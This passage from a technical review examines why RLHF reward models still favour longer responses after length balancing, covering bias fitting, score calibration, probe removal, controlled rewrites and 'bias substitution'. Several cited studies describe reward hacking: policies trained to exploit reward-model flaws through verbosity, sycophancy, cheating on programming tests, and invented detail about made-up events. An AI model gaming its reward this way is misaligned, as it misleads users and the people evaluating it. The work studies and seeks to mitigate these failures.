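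Yang and colleagues then regenerated the weaker answer in 300 of these pairs, making it longer than the better one by about as much as it had been shorter. When the same lawyers judged the pairs again, the better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

We can separate the effects of quality and length if we assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. The better answer started 20.3 points above 50%, which is quality plus length, and ended 6.3 points below, which is quality minus length. Quality is therefore worth 7.0 points and length 13.3, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage.

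This still doesn't show that the lawyers were biased. The regenerated answers had more room and may have covered more legal points, which a lawyer could reasonably value, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But two other results suggest a preference for length itself. In the original pairs, the size of the length gap made little difference to how often the better answer won. It won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, where it was typically more than 962 words longer. If the lawyers were responding to extra information, the win rate should presumably have risen more. And when lawyers graded answers against checklists written by legal experts, the better answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time. The checklists may have missed real merits, but they were written to capture what a client needs.

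To tell wanted information from a taste for length, researchers need something other than more preference labels. They can write pairs of responses that differ only in length or only in content. Kim, Oh and Lee generate such pairs for training in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. Tests such as the maths questions in *One Bias After Another* apply the same idea to finished reward models by varying length while holding correctness fixed. Researchers can also judge responses by a standard other than preference, such as whether a reader can complete the task afterwards.

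A third, which Bu and colleagues described but didn't carry out, would be to have people read the prompts without the responses and say how much detail each one calls for. If the length preference that remains on RLCD after balancing tracks wanted information, it should be strong on the prompts that call for detail and close to zero on the rest. If it is equally strong on both kinds of prompt, users' wishes can't explain it.

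## Explanation four: balance in the training set does not carry over to the responses being scored

Length balancing covers only the training pairs. During policy training, the reward model scores new responses that the policy writes to prompts the developer chooses. A reward model that is neutral about length on the balanced pairs may not be neutral on these responses.

### A different mix of prompts

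Some invented numbers show how much an imbalance between kinds of prompt can matter. Suppose 100 pairs all have the same length gap, 60 of them for requests to explain something and 40 for short factual questions. The longer response wins 60 pairs in total, so balancing deletes 20 of those. If it picks them at random, it removes a third of the longer winners from each kind of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Longer won, before | Shorter won, before | Longer won, after | Shorter won, after |
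|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 45 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Factual question | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt fits each row separately. It scores a longer explanation ln(30/15) = 0.69 higher than a shorter one, and a longer factual answer ln(25/10) = 0.92 lower. Over the 80 remaining pairs, the longer response scores 0.01 lower on average, so the model looks neutral on length.

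Suppose the developer then trains the policy on prompts, 80% of which ask for an explanation. The longer response scores 0.37 higher on average. If the starting policy is equally likely to write either response and $\beta$ is 0.2, the trained policy writes the longer one 78% of the time. Some of this preference for length may be justified, but the training set's totals would be balanced either way.

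The results after balancing fit this account fairly well. The correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, where the prompts are mostly of one kind (open questions on WebGPT, technical questions on Stack). It persisted on RLCD and partly on Anthropic's dialogue data, and requests in dialogues vary widely. But four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and dialogues differ from WebGPT and Stack in more than their prompts.

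Some evidence also counts against this explanation. A reward model has to use the prompt to learn a different length preference for each kind of question, but the models that Cai's group tested mostly preferred the same response when they saw the wrong prompt or no prompt. This evidence isn't decisive, because a response often shows what kind of question it answers.

A developer could balance the pairs by length separately for each kind of prompt. That requires sorting the prompts first, and finer categories leave fewer pairs to match within each one.

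### Samples from a single policy

The two responses in a preference pair often come from different sources. In RLCD, for example, they are generated from two different instructions. In best-of-N selection or PPO, the reward model scores responses that one policy wrote under one instruction. Length and detail could be more closely linked in these responses, because a model writing in a consistent style may produce longer responses mainly by adding material.

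Any correction for length that the reward model learned depends on how closely length and number of items were linked in training. In the 100-pair example from the proxy explanation, the longer response had more items in 75% of pairs, and the model with both features scored it only 0.04 lower on average. With the same weights, the longer of two policy samples would score 0.32 higher on average if it had more items 95% of the time, and 0.31 lower if it had more items only 60% of the time.

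Kim and colleagues note that content and length usually change together, so natural responses cover only a narrow range of the possible combinations. The training data therefore gives a reward model little guidance when a policy writes something outside that range.

The most direct evidence comes from policies trained with DPO, which have an implicit reward equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability before training. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a 2024 study by Park's group found that this reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data from the training distribution but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. Adding a length penalty to the objective made responses shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on policy samples in 11 of 12 settings.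 If the relation is roughly linear, that corresponds to an absolute correlation of 0.44 to 0.61.

Park's group did not balance the pairs, and an implicit reward may behave differently from a separate reward model. Nobody has published the equivalent comparison for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues measured the remaining length correlation on sampled responses but did not report how often the balanced reward model favours the longer response in held-out balanced pairs. If it did so about half the time, the preference would have to come from the change from balanced pairs to sampled responses. If it did so well over half the time, the model would favour length even on balanced pairs, and this explanation would be much weaker for RLCD.

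### A relation that bends

Balancing also does not control for the absolute length of the responses. In the earlier example, the response closer to 200 tokens won every balanced pair. If a policy wrote responses of 50 to 150 tokens, a reward model trained on those pairs would give a higher score for every extra token.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data and found that the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, it rose noticeably more slowly, and in some cases it fell slightly. They did not balance the pairs by length, so their result shows that the relation between length and score can be nonlinear, but not that it remains so after balancing.

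This explanation does not seem to fit RLCD. Its responses are far shorter than those on Stack, where the length preference disappeared, but balancing works within each dataset. If the longer response wins more often among RLCD's shortest responses, the shorter one must win more often among its longer responses. Even before PPO, the RLCD policy's responses were longer than the average in the data, so they should not all fall on the rising part of the curve.

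Bias fitting, the method that Zhao's group developed, is meant to remove a curved relation. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length preference.
2. Train a small network $f$ that sees only the length of a response and tries to predict the reward model's score.
3. Continue training the reward model with an added penalty for agreeing with $f$, switching between the two networks every 8 steps so that $f$ keeps up with the changes.

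The losses for the small network and for the reward model in the third stage are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\big|\rho\big(r, f(\text{len})\big)\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\text{len})\big)\big|$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss. Of all functions of length, the one that correlates best with the score is the average score at each length. If $f$ fits well, the penalty therefore reaches zero only when the average score is the same at every length. A simple correlation with length could be zero for a model that prefers medium-length responses.

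Zhao's group compared bias fitting with an ordinary reward model, a fixed length penalty, and ODIN, which has separate outputs for length and quality. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, trained on 30,000 pairs, and tested on about 5,000.

| Reward model | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, chosen longer | Qwen, rejected longer | Gemma, all pairs | Gemma, chosen longer | Gemma, rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
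| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. The figures also imply that Qwen's rate of picking the longer response fell from about 65% of pairs to 57%, and Gemma's from about 69% to 54%. The repaired models therefore still favoured longer responses, but no more than the annotators, who picked them 58% of the time.

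The repaired models also led to better policies, as judged by GPT-4. The next table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval. The average response length, in tokens, is in brackets. For the DPO columns, each reward model relabelled 8,000 preference pairs, and the researchers trained a policy on the new labels.

| Reward model | Best of 8, Qwen | Best of 8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
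|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
| Length penalty | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (115) | 63.5% (168) | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) |
| Bias fitting | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

Bias fitting had the highest win rate in all four columns, 2 to 4 points above the ordinary reward model. The researchers report no error bars. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the consistency of the gains is stronger evidence than any single gain. The comparison with the length penalty suggests that a straight-line correction misses something. But it doesn't establish that the bend was the reason, because bias fitting also changes how the reward model is trained and the penalty does not.

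Bias fitting uses batches that mix responses to different prompts, so it flattens the relation between score and length across the pooled responses. Zhao's group did not report the correlation among responses to the same prompt.

### Score calibration and best-of-64 selection

A different repair shows how much the two correlations can differ. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by pooling many scored responses and fitting a smooth curve of score against length, using a local regression that gives nearby lengths more weight, and then subtract the curve from the scores. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

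The method also assumes that responses of different lengths have the same true reward on average, which rules out any legitimate link between length and quality.

Calibration worked well by the paper's own measures. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Calibration combined with a length penalty raised the RewardBench score by 3.11 points on average. Using calibrated scores to choose training pairs for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by roughly 7 to 10 points.

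They also found that a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character helped on RewardBench but was less effective on AlpacaEval, probably because the length gaps are larger on AlpacaEval. On RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by fewer than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% on AlpacaEval, so the same penalty shifts the scores more there.

Lamparth and colleagues then tested calibration on best-of-N selection. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write 64 responses to each prompt, and used each of five reward models to pick the highest-scoring one. Four of the reward models are recent, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and the fifth is an older DeBERTa model. The team fitted each correction on some AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on 512 others.

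The average absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended, but the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Another repair, tested for comparison, removes a length direction from the reward model's internal representation. A linear probe finds this direction by contrasting long and short responses to the same prompt. The win rates compare the responses picked after each repair with those picked before it, so 50% means no change.

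| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, unrepaired | After calibration | After probe removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
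| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The rise from 0.103 to 0.116 is small. The clearer result is that all three Skywork models went from mildly favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones, even though the pooled figure suggested that the length preference had nearly gone.

Simple algebra can explain this. If the relation is roughly linear, the pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope between prompts and the slope within them:

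$$b_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, b_{\text{between}} + (1-\lambda)\, b_{\text{within}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in length that lies between prompts. Subtracting the pooled slope from every score leaves a within-prompt slope of

$$b_{\text{within}} - b_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{within}} - b_{\text{between}})$$

So calibration overcorrects whenever prompts with longer responses score higher by more than the within-prompt slope predicts. If those prompts score lower instead, calibration adds credit for length.

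Lamparth's results on 807 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, look like the second case. After calibration, all five reward models had positive within-prompt correlations. For the four recent models, these were larger in size than before calibration (0.074 to 0.146, compared with at most 0.030). Hard problems probably need longer solutions and get lower scores, though Lamparth's group did not test this.

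On AlpacaEval, probe removal brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models, presumably because the probe was fitted on responses to the same prompt. Removal also improved the win rate for four of them. But the Allen model did worst after probe removal, at 46.2%, even though its correlation was then almost exactly zero, so a small correlation doesn't guarantee better choices. Calibration helped two models slightly, hurt two slightly, and made no significant difference to the fifth. On GSM8K, calibration cut the Allen model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the others' by less than a point.

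The win rates are less certain than their significance tests suggest, because the length-controlled measure still varies somewhat with length. Lamparth's group also used one calibration strength for every model, and a developer who tuned it for each model might get better results.

Calibration is only an analogy for length balancing. It changes the scores, not the training data. It also fails in a way that balancing can't, because it compares responses across prompts, whereas both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The two methods share only the general weakness that a correction fitted to one set of comparisons may not work on another.

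The unrepaired correlations are more useful for judging how large the problem is today. For the four recent reward models on AlpacaEval, they range from −0.061 to 0.134, against 0.55 to 0.72 for the unbalanced models of 2023. These figures can't be compared directly, because the 2023 ones come from eight responses per prompt and from different prompts and policies. But according to Lamparth's group, the developers of the recent models had already curated their training data for length, so some of the drop may come from data repairs that did carry over.

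A correlation of 0.134 between score and length still makes the chosen response somewhat longer when there are many to choose from. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the highest of 64 scores is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the response with that score is about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average. At a correlation of 0.72, it would be about 1.7 standard deviations longer.

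## Tests of whether the score follows length or its correlated features

The four explanations make different predictions about two responses that have the same content but different lengths. A reward model that learned to reward length itself would score the longer one higher, while a model that rewards detail or list items would not be expected to. In natural pairs the longer response usually contains more, so researchers have to construct pairs with the same content.

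### The two-by-two test

The most informative test is to score four versions of one response: short with few items, short with many, long with few, and long with many. The table gives invented scores from two reward models. The first adds 0.9 points for more items and subtracts 0.5 for more length, using rounded weights from the earlier 100-pair example. The second adds 0.4 points for more length and none for more items.

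| Version of the response | Model that rewards items | Model that rewards length |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens, 2 items | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 tokens, 4 items | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 tokens, 2 items | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 tokens, 4 items | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In natural data, the short response usually has 2 items and the long one has 4. Both models score the long one 0.4 higher, so they seem to have the same length preference. Only the other two versions reveal the difference. Writing $R_{s2}$ for the score of the short version with 2 items, $R_{l4}$ for the long version with 4, and so on, the two effects are

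$$\text{length effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{l2} - R_{s2}) + (R_{l4} - R_{s4})\big]$$

$$\text{item effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{s4} - R_{s2}) + (R_{l4} - R_{l2})\big]$$

The model that rewards items has a length effect of −0.5 and an item effect of 0.9. The other model has a length effect of 0.4 and an item effect of 0. A researcher would average these effects over many prompts, then repeat the test with detail in place of items, and again with structure.

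For a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs, the explanations predict:

| Explanation | Longer, same features | More features, same length |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated proxies | Same score or lower | Higher score |
| Easy pairs | Higher score | No clear prediction |
| Wanted information | Same score or lower | Higher score, if the user wants the addition |
| Balance doesn't carry over | No change on average for responses like the training pairs, but a change for the policy's responses | May also differ between the two sets |

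Under the proxy explanation, the score could fall with length because the model has learned part of the correction for length.

The easy-pairs row is for cases like the earlier 80-pair example, where the model learned to penalize repetition and then to reward length. If the researcher lengthens the response by repeating sentences, the penalty for repetition could hide the reward for length.

The proxy and wanted-information explanations make the same predictions when the added features are useful. To separate them, the researcher also has to add false or irrelevant details. Only a model that rewards detail as such would score responses higher for these additions. To test the fourth explanation, the researcher has to run the whole test twice, once on responses resembling the training pairs and once on samples from the policy, and report results separately for each kind of prompt.

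### Why features are hard to vary alone

Adding a third symptom to a list of two changes both the number of items and the length of the response. Deleting words elsewhere can restore the length, but it also removes other content, perhaps an explanation of the first symptom.

Adding length without content is no easier, because it requires repetition, filler or long-winded phrasing, all of which are faults. The answers that Hu's group pasted together, for example, were obviously repetitive. A good reward model should score such responses lower, so a lower score doesn't show that the model penalises length.

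Structure is easier to vary, because turning a paragraph into bullet points changes few words. A specific phrase can sometimes replace a vague one of the same length. For example, "There are many brands to choose from" and "try Tostitos or Doritos with melted cheese" both have seven words, although the brand names may take more tokens.

If a rewrite can't keep the length exactly the same, the researcher can measure the length difference and correct for it. Suppose one rewrite adds an item and 12 words and raises the score by 0.5, while another adds 12 words of filler and lowers it by 0.1. If the effects add up, the item itself adds 0.6. This assumes that 12 words of filler lower the score as much as the 12 words that express the item, which may be wrong.

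Rewriting can also leave traces of the rewriting model's style. In *One Bias After Another*, Daniel Fein and colleagues compared reward scores with how typical each response was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were above 0.2. Comparing two rewrites of a response, instead of a rewrite and the original, should cancel some of this effect.

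### Concise and wordy maths answers

Fein and colleagues came close to varying length alone. They used the GSM8K school maths problems because a correct solution can be short or long. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, which raised its average to 477 words, and left the incorrect solution unchanged. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or wordy.

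They also tried to remove the bias with the linear probe from the earlier best-of-64 comparison, this time fitted to maths solutions. Just before a reward model produces a score, its internal state is a long list of numbers $h$. The researchers averaged $h$ over the wordy correct solutions, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction $p$. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along it:

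$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The score is usually a weighted sum of these numbers, $w^\top h$, plus a constant. In that case, removing the wordy direction $p$ changes the score by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The wordiest responses lose the most points if the direction's weight, $w^\top p$, is positive, and gain the most if it is negative.

The researchers tested the five reward models from the best-of-64 comparison. The table shows how often each scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

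| Reward model | Concise, before removal | Wordy, before removal | Concise, after removal | Wordy, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Allen | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length, but when the correct solution was wordy, the model scored it higher 84% of the time. The accuracy of the four recent models instead fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was wordy, so they often scored a shorter wrong answer higher. Removing the direction reduced these drops to between 3 and 6.4 points and left accuracy on the concise solutions almost unchanged. The improvement for the Llama-based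 Skywork model was not statistically significant.

However, the rewriting prompt called for more explanation, context and detail on each step, so the wordy solutions were more detailed as well as longer, like the 100-token version with 4 items in the invented example. For the four recent models, the penalty for the extra 306 words must have outweighed any credit for the extra detail, but the experiment can't measure the two separately. The rewriting model might also have introduced mistakes, which would justifiably lower the score. And a school maths problem doesn't need a 477-word solution, so the penalty for length may be partly correct.

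The probe, a simple classifier that used the internal states of the four recent models, separated wordy solutions from concise ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random wordy solution above a random concise one, so guessing gives 0.5. After the researchers removed one direction from those states, a new classifier reached only 0.51 to 0.77. Wordiness therefore lies largely along a single direction, but this test also leaves unclear whether that direction represents length, detail, or both.

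Another result fits the proxy explanation better. The researchers scored responses from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench that covers many kinds of prompt. On these prompts, the four models that penalized wordy maths solutions still gave longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Removing the length direction raised these correlations slightly, to between 0.31 and 0.50, but only the Allen model's increase, from 0.37 to 0.44, was significant.

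We would expect this from a model that rewards features that correlate with length and partly corrects for them with a length penalty. Removing the penalty leaves the reward for those features, as in the 100-pair example, where subtracting the length term increased the longer response's advantage. But the correlations were computed across responses to different prompts, so they may not hold within prompts. Better responses in RewardBench 2 may also tend to be longer.

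For DeBERTa, removal cut the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 26.4% before removal, against 70% to 89% for the other models, so its scores contained little information about quality to separate from length.

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to developers curating the four recent models' training data against verbosity. DeBERTa's developers made no such correction. The paper doesn't describe any of the five training sets as length-balanced, so its results can't show what bias remains after balancing.

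### Rewrites at a similar length

The other half of the two-by-two test changes features while length stays the same. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did something similar with the Llama-based Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They looked for attributes that the reward model favours but a more capable judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes.

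For each attribute, language models rewrote a response twice, once so that it had the attribute and once so that it didn't. The instructions told them to make minimal edits and not to change the overall length or content significantly. The strength of the reward model's bias towards an attribute is the average difference in score:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{\text{with}}) - R(x, y_{\text{without}})\big]$$

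Rewriters from three companies made the final pairs, so that the quirks of any one of them would matter less.

The candidate attributes came from an automated search. A language model read sampled responses with their scores and guessed what the high-scoring ones had in common. The researchers tested the guesses, kept the best ones, had a language model propose variations, and repeated the process. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidates, which came from seven of the topics.

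On new prompts, 10 of the 17 passed both tests, meaning that the reward model significantly favoured the attribute and the judge significantly disliked it. Since the candidates had already survived several rounds of selection, this doesn't mean that the reward model favours 10 in 17 bad attributes. Several candidates involved adding detail, items or structure:

| Attribute | Topic of the prompts | Reward model favours it | Judge dislikes it |
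|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of technical terms in brackets | The model's consciousness | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | Yes | Yes |
| Checklist of 3–4 steps for reporting the behaviour | Help with unethical behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Silent variant of every idea | TikTok videos | Yes | No |
| Long bullets or paragraphs, not short lines | TikTok videos | No | Yes |
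| Notes on assumptions and edge cases | Debugging Python | No | No |

Four of the six attributes raised the score significantly. Long bullets, the attribute closest to a change in length, did not. But a checklist or a quotation is hard to add without adding words, even for a rewriter told not to change the length. Wang and colleagues report that the pairs passed several checks that they differed only in the intended attribute. Small differences in length would still matter if the reward model gave much weight to length.

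The unsourced quotation led the researchers to test the effect of false detail. They had the rewriters add specific, invented details to responses to prompts about events that never happened. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge chose the response with the invented details only 15.6% of the time.

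This is the strongest evidence that recent reward models reward detail for reasons other than its usefulness. A user who asks about a made-up event needs to know that it didn't happen. Some credit for detail may still be justified, since a model that can't check facts may reward specifics because they are usually true.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of formatting on two sets of prompts, a broad mixture of 512 and a narrow set of 64 requests for how-to guides:

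| Feature added | Change in score, broad prompts | Change in score, how-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| List | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Bold | 0.39 | 1.04 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Exclamations | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

A list made no difference to the score on the broad prompts but raised it by 2.3 points on the how-to prompts. This fits the wanted-information explanation, because people who ask for instructions often want numbered steps. It also fits the explanation that balance doesn't carry over. A single average can mislead for structure, as it can for length, because it depends on the mix of prompts. If a fifth of a developer's prompts asked for how-to guides and the rest behaved like the broad mixture, a list would raise the score by about 0.5 points on average. If four fifths did, the average increase would be about 1.8 points.

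The search avoided attributes that need major changes to a response, so it could not test length properly. However, it happened to include two crude ways to lengthen a response without adding content. On questions about politics, repeated or doubled words lowered the score by 0.76 points, while extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The triple-space version was one of the 10 attributes that passed both final tests. Doubled words add tokens, and extra spaces add characters and probably tokens, so a simple reward for length would have raised the score in both cases. Both changes also make the text faulty, so they provide limited evidence about ordinary long responses.

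Both studies tested the Llama-based Skywork model, so we can compare their results. The model scored responses higher when they had more detail at roughly the same length, even when the added detail was false, and it scored maths solutions lower when they were much longer. The proxy explanation predicts this combination. But the studies used different prompts and rewrites, and the maths rewrites added detail as well as length. Wang and colleagues don't mention length balancing either, so the only known correction to this model's data is the curation against verbosity. The model's preference for length among responses to the same prompt was already small.

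### Length and sycophancy inside the reward model

A length direction might also capture features other than detail. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to get high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its flaws. They also trained a classifier to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal state. They found that a classifier trained on one kind of unwanted behaviour could recognize another.

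Beigi and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained to detect one behaviour could detect another, using excessive length, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and cheating on programming tests. A classifier trained on length or sycophancy detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to the 0.79 to 0.82 that classifiers reached on the behaviour they were trained on. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of these and the programming exploits. They relate this pattern to the reward model's internal state, in which the programming exploits form a separate cluster.

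The overlap was large enough to affect what policies learned. Reducing the reward for responses that a classifier trained only on sycophancy flagged as suspicious cut the average response from 347 tokens to 178. Using a classifier trained on length instead cut it to 162 tokens. The length classifier also lowered the rate of sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%.

If a reward model represents length and sycophancy exploits similarly, a direction that separates long responses from short ones may also capture some sycophancy. The effect of removing that direction could then not be attributed to length alone. Lamparth and colleagues similarly argue that unwanted features are correlated, and in their training runs a length penalty made a policy overconfident.

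However, successful transfer is only indirect evidence of closeness. Length and sycophancy occur in ordinary prose, and cheating on programming tests occurs in code, so the classifier may work better on familiar kinds of text. It might also detect a general sign that a response scores higher than it should, since the researchers selected its exploit examples by the same criteria for every behaviour. The study doesn't measure whether detail or list items are close to length, and it doesn't mention training a reward model on length-balanced pairs.

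### What a test on balanced data would need

None of these three studies ran the two-by-two test on a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs, so the proxy explanation has only indirect support. A recent reward model gives higher scores to detail and, on some prompts, to lists, but none of the studies measured how much of the length preference that remains after balancing comes from these features.

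Tools already exist for measuring whether the score follows length or its correlated features. *BiasReducer* (2026) treats length, verbosity and formatting as separate attributes and uses controlled rewrites to increase or decrease most of its attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters and paragraphs separately. *RewardExplainer* (2026) ran an automated search over 50 response pairs and identified redundant elaboration as one of six likely ways to exploit the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Redundant text adds length but little new information, so some models may reward something besides detail.

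RLCD is the obvious place to start because most of its length preference remained after balancing. A researcher could retrain the RLCD reward model, have several language models write the four versions of a few hundred responses, and check their word and item counts before scoring them. If the longer version scored higher with the same content, the model would have learned to reward length itself. If only the added items or details raised the score, the researcher could then make those details false and rescore the responses.

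## What happens when length alone is suppressed, and when several features are

If the proxy explanation is right, suppressing several features should work better than suppressing length alone. If detail, list items or structure account for part of the preference for length, suppressing only length leaves those features rewarded, and a policy can still raise its score by producing them. Researchers have built both kinds of repair, although most edit the scores or the training objective and leave the preference pairs unbalanced.

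### Bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call a repair "bias substitution" when it suppresses one unwanted feature but shifts optimization onto another, with no gain in true quality. To distinguish this from other outcomes, they compare a policy trained on the original reward model with one trained on the repaired model. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

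| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Some other unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for a clean success, because the gain from removing the first feature hides the harm from the second. In another category, the outcome of a repair depends on the data used to estimate the correction, for example on whether people or a language model labelled it.

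The right-hand column counts any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. If a length penalty also made a policy use fewer pointless lists, that would count as a change, so a change in this column doesn't by itself show that the policy has started exploiting another feature.

A simple case shows which way other features should move. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that those features follow a joint normal distribution among the starting policy's responses to a prompt. By the formula for the optimal policy, a penalty of $\lambda$ points per token changes the average of a feature $f$ by

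$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, L)$$

Penalizing length therefore reduces features that are more common in the policy's longer responses and increases those that are more common in its shorter ones. Detail might still end up above its level before training, because it is still rewarded, but the penalty itself reduces it. So a length penalty should lead the policy to make more flat statements without caveats, for example, rather than add detail in place of length.

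The covariance in this formula is that of the starting policy, and a fixed test set of other models' responses contains no information about it. Lamparth and colleagues use this idea to prove their main theorem, which states that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every response. In the proof, they keep the reward model, the repair and the test set the same and vary only the starting policy. Every test score is the same for all four policies they consider, but each policy leads to a different outcome.

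The table gives an invented version, with accuracy as true quality and confidence as the other unwanted feature:

| The starting policy's longer responses are | Effect of a length penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, equally confident | Accuracy rises, confidence stays the same | Successful mitigation |
| Less accurate, less confident | Accuracy and confidence both rise | Contaminated success |
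| More accurate, less confident | Accuracy falls, confidence rises | Bias substitution (harmful) |
| More accurate, equally confident | Accuracy falls, confidence stays the same | Overcorrection |

A second theorem shows that researchers can always tell the outcomes apart if they measure true quality and every unwanted feature on responses from both trained policies. In practice, they need a good stand-in for true quality and a complete list of unwanted features, and preference data can't fully supply either. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies, with either best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

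They surveyed 30 published works on repairs and found none that reports enough to establish a clean success. In five, including the calibration and probe removal from the best-of-64 comparison, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others report better policies but not how other unwanted features changed.

### A length penalty during training

To see substitution happen, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the Llama-based Skywork reward model. The training algorithm was GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. They subtracted a penalty from each score,

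$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

and set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs at each value. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
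| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

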